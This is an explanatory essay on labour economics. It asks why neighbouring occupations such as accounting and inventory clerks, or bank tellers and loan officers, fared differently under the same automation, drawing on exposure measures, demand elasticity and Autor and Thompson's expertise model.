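# Why neighbouring occupations fare differently under the same automating technology

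## Occupations, tasks and exposure

In 1980 the United States had about 1.62 million accounting clerks, who recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and about 540,000 stock and inventory clerks, who counted goods and worked out prices. Over the next four decades computers took over much of the routine work in both occupations. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) estimates that by 2018 the number of accounting clerks had fallen to 1.11 million and their hourly pay had risen 39% after inflation, while the number of inventory clerks had grown to 1.48 million and their hourly pay had fallen 13%.

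Economists usually predict the effects of automation from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or substantially speed up. They expect the most exposed occupations to suffer most, so it is puzzling when neighbouring occupations with equal exposure fare differently. David Autor and Neil Thompson, both at MIT, trace this expectation to three bodies of work. Human capital theory treats a skill as a good with a single price, so a fall in demand for routine record-keeping should hurt everyone who sells it. Models that divide production into tasks predict that workers who lose similar tasks to machines will fare similarly. Studies that score occupations for exposure assume, with less formal theory behind them, that a large exposed share probably means falling demand and lower pay. In their lecture slides, *Expertise* (2026), Autor and Thompson write that economists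 "habitually equate" exposure with job loss.

### Occupations and their tasks

A job is the set of activities one person performs, and an occupation is a group of jobs that share certain defining tasks. The official US list of occupations is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The current version, from 2018, has 867 detailed occupations, grouped into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code, and the first two digits give the major group. A staff nurse in a coronary care unit is classed as a registered nurse (29-1141), while a nurse practitioner, who must have specialised graduate education, has a separate code (29-1171).

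Occupational coders classify people by the work they do, not by job title, and some of their rules affect comparisons between neighbouring occupations. When a job straddles two occupations, coders normally assign it to the one that demands more skill. If software takes over a clerk's posting and adding-up and leaves mostly accountant's work, a survey may start to count that clerk as an accountant, so one occupation shrinks and the other grows although the clerk has not changed jobs. Under a guideline in BLS's *2018 SOC User Guide Classification Principles and Coding Guidelines* (2017), licensed and unlicensed people who do the same work share a code unless the definition specifies otherwise, which can hide any difference the licence makes. Some neighbouring occupations, such as airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers, share a single code, so counts by SOC code cannot show what happened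 to flight engineers.

Researchers get task data from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and conditions of each occupation. Its August 2026 release holds 18,838 task statements, about twenty for each of the 923 occupations with detailed data. Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. The database also links the statements to some 2,000 standard work activities, so researchers can see when differently worded tasks in two occupations involve the same activity.

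O\*NET is much less useful for studying the past, because its predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, worded tasks differently and the two lists can't be compared directly. To identify the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018, Autor and Thompson converted each task description into numbers representing its meaning, measured the distance between each old description and each new one, and treated any two within a set distance as the same task. The tasks an occupation appears to have "lost" therefore depend partly on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

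Most exposure scores start from task lists like these. If an occupation has ten tasks of equal weight and a technology could do or greatly speed up four of them, its exposure is 40%. The score measures only what is feasible. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), criticises exposure measures for ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. The definition also counts a task as exposed whether the machine does it alone or helps a person do it twice as fast, though the consequences for the person are quite different.

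### What happens when a machine takes a task

The task model is economists' standard account of automation. In this model, a firm must complete a set of tasks to make each unit of output, and it assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Doing more of one task cannot make up for leaving out another. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' example of a car assembly line, extra welding does not replace missing brakes. When machines improve or get cheaper, firms shift some tasks from workers to machines.

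The immediate effect is displacement, the loss of the work in those tasks. Suppose a report needs ten hours of labour and software takes over four of them. At the old volume of reports, the firm needs 40% fewer hours. But each report now costs less to produce, and if some of the saving reaches customers, they may buy more. Sales would have to rise by two-thirds (ten divided by six is 1.67) to restore the original hours. Economists call this gain in demand for labour from cheaper output the productivity effect. It can be small when machines are only slightly better than the workers they replace, because they displace just as much work but save very little. Acemoglu and co-authors call this "so-so automation".

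A technology can also raise demand for labour by creating new tasks that firms give to people, as smartphones did for app developers. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Whether total demand for labour rises or falls depends on the balance between displacement, productivity growth and new tasks, which has shifted over time. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attributed slower US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

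An exposure score is mainly relevant to displacement. It doesn't measure how much more customers would buy at a lower price, or show which occupation would take on the new tasks. Two occupations with the same exposure can therefore fare differently without contradicting the broad logic of the model. The two kinds of clerk are hard to explain with the simpler versions, however, and Autor and Thompson attribute this to the assumption that firms can assign tasks one at a time, with no task tied to others in the same job.

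In its basic form, the model compares one settled state of the economy with another and assumes that displaced workers move straight into other work, perhaps at lower pay. In reality, some spend months unemployed. An occupation can also shrink because employers do not replace people who retire, so a falling employment count alone does not show whether workers changed jobs, became unemployed or retired.

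### Adjacency and divergence

Two occupations are adjacent if they share tasks, workplaces or customers and meet the same technology at about the same time. Typists and secretaries shared an office, and pilots and flight engineers shared a cockpit. The accounting and inventory clerks are a looser case, since they shared routine record-keeping more than a workplace. Closeness in the SOC is a rough guide to adjacency at best. O\*NET's lists of related occupations may be a better one. They now cover all 923 of its data-level occupations, and O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) attributes them to machine learning with review by occupational analysts. But the lists reflect how close occupations are today, and a technology may have made two of them less similar since it arrived.

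Neighbouring occupations diverge when employment, pay or both rise in one and fall in the other after the technology spreads. Employment and pay need separate columns because they often move in different directions. Accounting clerks lost half a million jobs but gained a good deal of pay, while inventory clerks gained jobs and lost pay, so it is hard to say which did better. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if the least experienced accounting clerks leave and the rest stay on at the same wage.

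The content of a job can also change. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that bank tellers moved from handling cash towards customer service while keeping the same job title. The work in an occupation can change almost completely while employment and pay stay the same, so data on either would not show the change.

Autor and Thompson state their predictions relative to the economy-wide average, so they count an occupation as declining if it grows more slowly than the workforce. Two neighbouring occupations can diverge on that measure while both add jobs. Requiring the raw numbers to move in opposite directions is a stricter test, which the clerk occupations meet on both employment and pay.

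### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison of neighbouring occupations uses the same technology, period and data series for both, and lists whatever else happened to either one at the time. Comparing them cancels out shocks that hit both, such as a recession, but not shocks that hit only one.

The most detailed US source on occupations is the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers, but BLS does not encourage people to use it to track change over time, as its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The survey used its own list of occupations until 1998 and has since used three versions of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). Each year's estimates pool three years of responses, so a sudden change shows up only gradually. Definitions can change even when names look stable. In the 2010 revision, for example, market research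 analysts came to include people who create marketing campaigns without necessarily doing market research. The survey also adopted a new estimation method in 2021, which BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* lists as a break in the series. Another break is expected because agencies are due to adopt a new classification from 2028, according to BLS's *2028 SOC Revision*.

The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed, so it undercounts occupations where many people work for themselves. Household surveys include them but collect only a brief description of each person's work, so they support fewer distinctions between similar occupations. For comparisons over long periods, researchers mostly use census and household data recoded into consistent occupational categories. Autor and Thompson use 303 such categories.

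The opening pair is well matched on period and data series, but less well on technology and other shocks. Computerization meant accounting software for the accounting clerks and handheld scanners and stock-management systems for the inventory clerks, so the technology is the same only in a broad sense. The other shocks are a serious problem for the comparison. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that online retail grew enormously over the same decades, and that Amazon, which helped to pioneer the new inventory systems, became the second-largest private employer in the United States. That boom would surely have added some inventory clerks whatever the scanners did to the job. For the accounting clerks, Autor and Thompson (2025) concede a rival explanation, that higher productivity may have satisfied the demand for bookkeeping, so that firms needed fewer people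 to do it. Their model rules this out by assumption.

Four historical pairs come close enough to these conditions to be worth comparing.

| Pair | Shared technology | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and inventory clerks | Accounting and stock-control software | 1980–2018 |
| Typists and secretaries | Word processors and personal computers | 1980s–2010s |
| Flight engineers and airline pilots | Automated cockpit systems | 1980s–2000s |
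| Computer programmers and software developers | Higher-level programming languages and tools | 1990s–2020s |

### Why chosen cases mislead

All four pairs were chosen because the two occupations in each fared differently, which makes divergence look more common than it is. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics that had selected their cases by outcome. When she used cases chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed in all three.

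Some neighbouring occupations would diverge by chance alone. If half of all occupations grow faster than the workforce and half grow more slowly, two chosen at random will fall into different groups half the time. Neighbours share customers and business cycles, so they should split less often, but a list of only the pairs that split cannot show how much less. Dramatic splits are also more likely to involve an unrelated shock that widened the gap, as online retail probably did for the clerks. And because any two occupations differ in many ways, someone who starts from a split will nearly always find a difference that seems to explain it. Testing that explanation requires checking whether the same difference also appears in pairs that stayed together, which the list leaves out.

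This criticism can go too far. Each pair compares two occupations that met the same technology and fared differently, whereas a study of revolutions that looks only at countries that had one lacks such a contrast. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, traces some of the disputes in this area to disagreement over how to define the outcome and what the right frame of comparison is. One well-matched pair is enough to show that equal exposure does not guarantee equal outcomes, but four hand-picked pairs are close to useless for establishing how often neighbouring occupations diverge or which mechanism usually drives them apart.

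Much of the writing on paired comparison assumes that researchers draw their cases systematically from a known population. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, calls this a major assumption for many of the topics political scientists study. Unlike revolutions, occupations have a complete list, so the assumption is reasonable for them. A researcher could draw pairs from O\*NET's related occupations without looking at their outcomes, then count how many pairs fared differently. Autor and Thompson test their explanation on all 303 occupations but do not group them into neighbours.

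## How much more is bought when the work gets cheaper

One rival explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks was that firms already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Whether cheaper work reduces employment depends on how much more of it customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

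### When productivity adds jobs

Suppose a technology raises output per worker by a factor A. Suppose also that labour is the only cost, that wages stay the same and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls to 1/A of its old level. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers buy Aᵉ times as much. But each worker now produces A times as much, so employment changes by the factor

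Aᵉ ÷ A = Aᵉ⁻¹

Jobs grow if e is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. At exactly 1 nothing changes, however large the productivity gain.

Say output per worker rises by half, so A is 1.5 and the price falls by a third. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 22% more. Firms need 1.22/1.5, or 0.82, of their old workforce, which is about 18% fewer jobs. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy 2.25 times as much and firms need 50% more workers. (Doubling a one-third price cut would suggest only 67% more purchases, but the response to each successive one percent compounds.)

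Labour is rarely the only cost. Suppose it makes up 40% of the cost of a unit, and rent, machines and materials cost the same as before. The same productivity gain cuts the cost of a unit from 1 to 0.6 + 0.4/1.5 = 0.87. Even with an elasticity of 2, customers buy only 33% more, and 1.33/1.5 is 0.89, so about 11% of the jobs disappear. Keeping every job would take an elasticity of about 2.8. For small productivity gains, the break-even elasticity is one divided by labour's share of the cost, which here is 2.5.

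A single occupation's wages are usually an even smaller share of costs. If tellers' pay were a fifth of a bank's costs, a small gain in their productivity would reduce teller jobs unless the elasticity of demand were above 5. Their colleagues would fare better, because the saving on tellers would make the bank's services cheaper, and employees whose own productivity had not changed would get more work from any rise in sales.

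### Cloth and saturated demand

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, argues that the elasticity of demand for a product changes as the product gets cheaper. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) uses two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. In all three, automation at first came with more jobs and later with fewer. Bessen notes that jobs in cotton textiles and steel grew for a century or more during rapid automation and fell sharply only afterwards. Over their whole history, the three industries have had more decades of job growth than of job loss, according to Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*.

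His explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. When cloth was expensive, a poor household bought it only for essential clothes, and many other uses were slightly too expensive. As the price fell, the household bought a second shirt, then bedding, then curtains. Eventually people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales very little.

An invented example shows how this makes jobs rise and then fall. There are 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10. Labour is the only cost and earns $1 an hour, so a yard that takes eight hours to make is priced at $8.

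| Price of a yard | Uses worth paying for | Hours per yard | Total hours of work | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | 8 | 160 | 4 |
| $5 | 50 | 5 | 250 | 1 |
| $2 | 80 | 2 | 160 | 0.25 |

The technology improves steadily throughout, and only the elasticity changes. Other common distributions of the values, including a bell curve, give the same pattern.

Bessen's account is fairly well supported for cloth, because he can compare what people bought with what they paid and does not have to infer elasticity from the number of jobs. But over those two centuries Americans also became richer and far more numerous, so they would have bought more cloth at any price, and imports took a growing share of the market in the later decades, when mills were closing. Bessen's data also cover industries rather than occupations, and an industry can grow while one of its occupations disappears.

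Still, his model gives one reason why neighbouring occupations can diverge. If one serves a nearly saturated market and the other serves a market with many unmet uses, the same productivity gain will shrink the first occupation and expand the second. AI tools began to make code cheaper in 2022, and economists now disagree about which kind of market software is.

### Tellers, cash machines and branches

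Bank tellers are the best-known example of an occupation that grew while machines took over its main task. A Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed the first automated teller machine (ATM) in the United States in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Customers were slow to adopt the machines. The blogger David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, recounts that Citibank invested $50 million in them in 1977, but most customers at a branch in Queens kept queuing for a teller. But an ATM transaction cost the bank 27 cents, against $1.07 at the counter, and the machines worked all night. The number of ATMs per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000.

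Between 1985 and 2002, the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000 while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015). The usual explanation, which Bessen made famous, is that ATMs made branches cheaper to run. The average branch needed about 21 tellers before ATMs and about 13 once they were widespread, so banks could afford to open more branches. Oks quotes David Autor's figures for 1988 to 2004, when tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. With less cash to count, tellers spent more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

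Autor's two figures do not quite produce the growth they are supposed to explain. Two-thirds as many tellers per branch, in 1.4 times as many branches, gives about 7% fewer tellers. Both changes are minimums, so the number of tellers could have risen or fallen slightly. Tellers also became a smaller share of total employment over the period, as Oks acknowledges, so they were a declining occupation throughout on the relative measure that Autor and Thompson use.

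Banks had another reason to open branches. Many states had long restricted where a bank could have offices, but they relaxed these rules in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 1994 Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Banks that had long wanted more branches could now open them, with or without ATMs. The old rules had even helped ATMs spread, because the law did not count an ATM as a branch, so a bank could install one where it could not open an office. National totals cannot separate the effect of cheaper branches from the effect of deregulation. Comparing states that changed their rules in different years might, since ATMs were spreading in all of them.

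### The fall after 2010

In the 2010s banks moved everyday banking onto smartphones, so customers could check a balance or deposit a cheque without going to a branch. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* explains that a 2003 law, the Check 21 Act, helped make phone deposits possible. Teller employment fell steeply, but published counts differ by hundreds of thousands.

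Three of the teller counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its employer survey found 544,150 tellers in May 2011 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*) and 329,480 in May 2025, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes BLS data. Its employment projections start from 560,000 teller jobs in 2010 in the 2012 edition of *Tellers*, and from 339,200 in 2025 in the current edition. Its household survey gives much lower numbers, which FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) lists by year.

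| BLS count | Who is included | Around 2010 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey | Full-time and part-time employees | 544,150 (2011) | 329,480 | −39% |
| Employment projections | All teller jobs | 560,000 | 339,200 | −39% |
| Household survey | Full-time employees only | 332,000 | 183,000 | −45% |

Part-time work accounts for about half of the gap. BLS reported in 2012 that about 27% of tellers worked part time, and adding them to the 332,000 in the household survey gives about 455,000. The rest probably comes from how the surveys count tellers. Employers report jobs, so someone with two teller jobs counts twice. The household survey counts that person once, and may put a teller who answers "customer service at a bank" in another occupation. Data USA's *Tellers* gives 248,195 for 2024, which is also a count of people. The Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*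 gives about 600,000 for 2010, which is too high for that year but close to the 607,960 that BLS found in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*.

The counts all show that roughly four in ten teller jobs disappeared, but they are much less reliable from one year to the next. The Ford School cites a 15% fall in teller jobs between 2022 and 2023, while in the household survey the number of full-time tellers fell from 164,000 to 163,000.

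The household and employer counts also differ on when the decline began, which affects the explanation. Oks uses the household figures, which show nearly as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007, to argue that the financial crisis was not the cause. But the employer count fell from about 608,000 to 560,000 over those three years, and mobile banking cannot explain that 8% drop because few people banked by phone then.

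Oks argues that the ATM took over a task inside the branch, where customers still came and banks still found uses for tellers, while the phone removed the reason to visit. Commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30%, mostly in wealthier areas that were likely to take up digital banking first. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

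ATMs made branch banking cheaper, and customers responded to the lower cost. Phones gave them a substitute, so they wanted fewer branch visits at any price. Elasticity describes only the response to price, so the formula needs another factor, D, for changes in demand that have other causes. Employment then changes by a factor of D × Aᵉ⁻¹. If D is small enough, jobs fall even where demand is elastic.

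The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives much the same reason for the decline, but it had trouble forecasting the size. In 2012 it said online and mobile banking would hold down the number of teller jobs, yet it still projected 567,300 of them for 2020. It counted 423,570 in May 2020, about a quarter fewer.

Branch closures also don't explain the whole fall in teller jobs. The US population grew by about 11% after 2009, so a 30% drop in branches per person means roughly 22% fewer branches. Tellers fell by 39%, so the average branch must have lost about a fifth of its tellers. Fewer visits or better machines could explain that loss. BLS expects video kiosks and more capable ATMs to keep reducing the number of tellers per branch, though Oks thinks this kind of task automation rarely displaces people.

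Several other changes affected branches at about the same time. Interest rates stayed close to zero for years after 2008, which reduced what banks earned on deposits and so the value of a branch. BLS noted in 2012 that some areas already had an abundance of banks after the rush to open branches. Oks also cites the fall in Bank of America's total staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but that covers all employees, and the company was also winding down much of the mortgage business it had bought during the crisis. As a reader commented under his post, online banking on computers was already widespread in 2005, while the number of tellers was still growing. Phones may have mattered because they could photograph a cheque, or because they reached people who never banked on a computer.

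The distinction between automating a task and making it unnecessary is useful, and it fits the timing better than a delayed effect of ATMs would. Oks extends it to AI, predicting that firms will displace few workers while they fit AI into existing jobs and many more once they reorganise around it. Two technologies in one industry are weak evidence for such a broad forecast.

### Tellers and loan officers

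Loan officers, who evaluate loan applications and approve them or recommend a decision, are close neighbours of tellers, who refer customers to them and sometimes become loan officers themselves. Computers changed loan officers' work too. In 2004 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Counselors and Officers* predicted only average job growth for them despite rising demand for loans, because technology was making approval simpler and faster. According to the Bureau's *Loan Officers*, most lenders now use underwriting software, which recommends a decision based on the applicant's finances, and simple consumer loans may need no human underwriting.

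Tellers and loan officers are far from an exact match. Tellers work almost entirely in banks and credit unions, but in the late 2000s only about 132,000 loan officers did, little more than a third of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wages for the 10 largest occupations*. Many of the others worked for mortgage companies with no tellers.

The counts below come from the employer survey's 2002 and 2023 pages for tellers and loan officers, its 2007 and 2011 pages for loan officers, and the teller figures already given.

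| May of each year, except 2002 | Tellers | Change | Loan officers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | | 218,470 | |
| 2007 | 607,960 | +15% | 356,990 | +63% |
| 2011 | 544,150 | −10% | 284,530 | −20% |
| 2023 | 340,820 | −37% | 321,090 | +13% |

Between 2011 and 2023 the number of tellers fell and the number of loan officers rose, although part of these changes may come from the survey's 2021 change of method. The rise in loan officers disappears if the comparison ends in 2025, when BLS put their number at 283,000, almost exactly the same as in 2011. Teller jobs fell by about four in ten over that longer period.

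The number of loan officers rises and falls with the mortgage market. In the household survey, the number of full-time loan officers and credit counsellors went from 269,000 in 2014 to 427,000 in 2021 and back to 295,000 in 2024, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2025). Cheap mortgages brought a wave of refinancing in 2020 and 2021, and interest rates then rose sharply. The jump between 2002 and 2007 came during the housing boom. These swings are much larger than any that faster loan processing could have caused by lowering prices, because borrowers care mainly about the interest rate, and the cost of an officer's time is a small part of what a loan costs them.

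So elasticity explains little of the divergence between tellers and loan officers. Tellers lost customers to a substitute, and loan officers depended on a credit cycle that had little to do with automation. Pay diverged in the opposite direction. Median teller pay rose from $24,100 in 2010 to $43,030 in 2025, or about 21% after inflation. Median loan officer pay rose from $56,490 to $76,690, but fell about 8% after inflation. Banks may have been hiring better-qualified tellers, and employers in general had to raise low wages after the pandemic.

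### When neighbours share a product

Tellers and loan officers sell different services, but many neighbouring occupations work on the same one, and elasticity of demand explains less of the difference in how they fare. Pilots and flight engineers flew on the same planes, so if cheaper flying brought in more passengers, it raised the need for both.

Suppose a technology raises output per worker by 50% in one occupation and by 10% in its neighbour, and the firm needs both to make each unit. If sales rise 30%, employment in the more automated occupation falls 13% (1.3/1.5) and employment in the other rises 18% (1.3/1.1). If sales rise only 5%, both shrink, by 30% and 5%. If sales rise 60%, both grow, by 7% and 45%. In every case the less automated occupation gains 36% relative to its neighbour. Demand elasticity doesn't affect that gap, but it does affect how much sales grow, and one occupation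 grows while the other shrinks only when sales growth falls between the two productivity gains.

So if two occupations contribute to the same product and gain equally in productivity, elasticity cannot explain why they fare differently. The cause must be something else, such as how the firm divides up the remaining tasks. Elasticity can explain a difference between equally affected occupations only if they serve different markets. This may be true of the accounting and inventory clerks, since a firm can run out of transactions to record while online shoppers go on ordering more goods.

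Testing that would take data on prices and quantities for each occupation's output. Bessen has such data for cloth, but there is none for tellers, because banks seldom charge for a visit to the counter and instead recover the cost through the account as a whole. Without price and quantity data, it is easy to argue in a circle by inferring elastic demand from an occupation's growth and saturated demand from its decline.

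The formula also holds wages fixed, so it can't be used to predict pay. For tellers, as for accounting and inventory clerks, jobs and pay moved in opposite directions. A change in demand for their work alone would normally move both in the same direction, because employers who need more people tend to have to pay more to get them.

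## Whether the machine takes the skilled tasks or the simple ones

When pay rises in an occupation while employment falls, or the reverse, economists usually suspect a change in the supply of workers. If fewer people can do a job, for example, employers hire fewer and pay each of them more. Autor and Thompson argue that automation can cause either pattern, depending on whether a machine takes over the skilled tasks in a job or the simple ones.

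Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, base their argument on expertise, the trained ability a task requires. They compare the median earnings of crossing guards, $36,370 a year, with those of air traffic controllers, $137,380. Both jobs consist of keeping traffic apart. Almost any adult could work as a crossing guard after a little instruction, but few people have the training to direct aircraft, and that scarcity keeps controllers' pay high.

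### A model of who qualifies

Autor and Thompson place every worker and trained task on one scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. A worker at 0.6 can do any task up to 0.6 and none above it, so experts can compete for simpler work but novices cannot compete for expert work. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, fall below the scale. Many of these are very hard for machines, but nearly every adult can do them without training, so workers earn no premium for doing them.

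An occupation is a bundle of tasks that runs from generic work up to its hardest task. Each worker must do every task in the bundle that machines do not, and someone who cannot do the hardest of these tasks produces nothing. Ability beyond what the occupation requires adds no output, so where the required level is 0.6, a worker with ability 0.9 produces no more than one with ability 0.6. The model takes these bundles as given. Autor and Thompson think firms keep easy and hard tasks together because handing work over to someone else is awkward. They give the example of professionals who file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows the reason for each one.

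Automation starts at the bottom of the scale and moves up. When it reaches 0.4, machines do every trained task rated 0.4 or lower in every occupation. A worker can then enter an occupation if either the worker or the machines can do its hardest task.

The figures below compare two invented occupations, a stock checker whose hardest task is at 0.3 and an analyst whose hardest task is at 0.8. The calculation uses the mix of generic and trained work from Autor and Thompson's illustrations.

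| | Stock checker | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks machines do when automation reaches 0.2 | 15% | 18% |
| Share of tasks machines do when automation reaches 0.4 | 22% | 36% |
| Workers who qualify when automation reaches 0.2 | 70% | 20% |
| Workers who qualify when automation reaches 0.4 | 100% | 20% |

The analyst gains even though machines take more of the analyst's tasks than of the stock checker's. Analysts spend the time they save on the rest of their work and produce more, and no newcomers can compete with them, so their pay rises. The stock checker's pay rises a little until automation reaches 0.3, then drops suddenly because everyone now qualifies for the job. Newcomers push the wage down to the general rate for untrained work, and employment jumps. An exposure index would have ranked the analyst as the more threatened.

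The jump in employment does not last in the model. As automation continues, untrained workers gradually move to occupations that lost their skilled tasks more recently, where each worker produces more. Automation always raises total output but always leaves some workers worse off.

The model is less convincing about why an occupation should shrink when it loses its simple tasks. Analysts must still do their hardest task, so the same 20% of workers qualify. In the formal model, the number of analysts stays the same and falls only relative to the occupations that newcomers are entering. Autor and Thompson go further in their verbal argument, saying that the pool of qualified workers shrinks. They also acknowledge that they test the model with each occupation's average expertise, although the model is about its most expert task. Losing simple tasks raises the average but doesn't change the entry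 requirement. For the pool to shrink, the occupation would have to take on harder tasks, or some of its workers must previously have done only the simple ones, which the model does not allow.

### The two clerks

Whether a task counts as skilled depends on the rest of the job. Computing prices was among the harder things an inventory clerk did. Once computers did it, inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing, which take little training. Basic bookkeeping was among an accounting clerk's easier tasks, and the work left after computers took it over was more often problem-solving that needs specialist knowledge. Autor and Thompson's model therefore predicts higher pay and relatively fewer jobs for accounting clerks, and lower pay and relatively more jobs for inventory clerks. Their estimates match all four predictions.

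| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.538 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change | −31% | +175% |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change | +39% | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned $1.23 an hour more than accounting clerks in 1980 and $5.74 less in 2018.

The predictions are about pay and employment relative to the economy as a whole. In Autor and Thompson's data, average real hourly pay rose by about a quarter over the period. Relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay rose only about 10%, while inventory clerks' pay fell about 30%. US employment grew by more than half, so accounting clerks' share of all jobs fell by more than half, and inventory clerks' share rose by about three-quarters.

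The accounting clerks' 39% pay rise may partly reflect a wider rise in women's pay, since most of them are women. Women's average hourly pay rose by about 40% between 1980 and 2018, against about 16% for men. Part of women's gain came from more education and from moving into better-paid occupations, so keeping pace within one occupation may be a real achievement. But pay also rose for women in jobs where computers played no special part, and comparing two clerk occupations cannot separate that trend from the effect of accounting software.

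The inventory clerks' pay is stronger evidence for the model. Online retail was adding jobs for them over the same decades, and growing demand normally raises pay. Their pay still fell, which suggests that many more people had become able to do the work, although weaker unions or a lower minimum wage after inflation could also have held it down.

### Scoring expertise from word frequency

To test the model on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson had to score how much expertise thousands of tasks require, including tasks that government analysts described in 1977. They based each score on how rare the words in the task's description are, without judging what the task involves.

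The idea comes from the Efficient Coding Hypothesis, which began in research on the senses. Applied to language, it holds that speakers weigh brevity against the risk of confusing the listener. Two economists who meet at a conference will say "elasticity" straight away, but if they meet on a plane, they will use a longer everyday explanation until they find out that they share a profession. Job descriptions are for the general public, so they should use a specialist word only when plain words would take too long.

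An expert word is rare, and its subject is easy to guess. "Elasticity" is nearly always a sign of economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in writing on medicine, law and literature, so it counts as less specialised. The word frequencies come from a guide for teachers that covers 140,000 words in 60,000 samples of text. On its scale, a word that scores 10 points higher is ten times as common. "Luminance" scores 30.5 and "color" 61.0, so "color" is roughly a thousand times as common.

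Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that rarer words score higher, and corrected it with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. They then averaged the word scores in each task and the task scores in each occupation. The final scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how far a typical occupation is from the average.

The scores predict pay. An occupation one standard deviation more expert than another paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and much of the difference remained after Autor and Thompson allowed for workers' education. But because the method ignores meaning, some of its results are odd. The task of putting inspection stickers on cars that pass and rejection stickers on cars that fail scores 2.4 standard deviations above average. Dental assistants rank above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers' tasks often score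 low because their descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans", and among managerial occupations, those with higher scores tend to pay less.

Some of these errors should cancel out when measuring how one occupation changed. Autor and Thompson identified the tasks each occupation lost and gained by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a description's meaning. They set the cutoff for a match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They compared lost tasks only with other 1977 tasks, and new tasks only with other 2018 tasks, so that a change in how analysts write descriptions would not look like a change in expertise.

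For file clerks, the method counts entering data on cards with a keypunch as a lost task and entering data into computer systems as a new one. Someone else might call these the same task on newer equipment. Still, the occupations with the most new tasks by this method also gained the most new job titles in a separate Census Bureau index, so the method seems to detect real change.

Losing tasks can raise or lower an occupation's expertise score. Dispatchers' score fell because they lost relatively expert tasks, while proofreaders' rose because they lost relatively simple ones.

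### Estimates for 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then compared changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment across 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. They estimated the effects of expertise and the number of tasks together, so each estimate holds the other factor constant. They also allowed for differences between 12 broad groups, such as clerical work and construction, so the estimates come largely from comparing occupations within the same group.

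| Change in an occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

More tasks bring more jobs and higher pay, as a rise in demand would. More expertise brings higher pay but fewer jobs, as a fall in the supply of qualified workers would. The two changes are only weakly related across occupations, so researchers can estimate their effects separately. An occupation can also lose many tasks and still come to require more expertise, in which case the two effects push pay in opposite directions.

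The estimates are firmer for pay than for employment. Pay rose with expertise whether the change came from losing simple tasks or from gaining expert ones. For employment, nearly all the evidence comes from lost tasks. The employment estimates for added tasks have the expected sign but are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Expertise also explains little of why occupations fare differently. The 12 broad occupational groups and the number of tasks together account for about 40% of the variation in pay growth, and adding expertise raises that to 43%. For employment, the share rises only from 42% to 44%. Most changes in expertise were small. Clerical and administrative occupations had the largest rise of any group, about 0.12 standard deviations over the whole period, which by these estimates corresponds to about 2% more pay and 6% fewer jobs.

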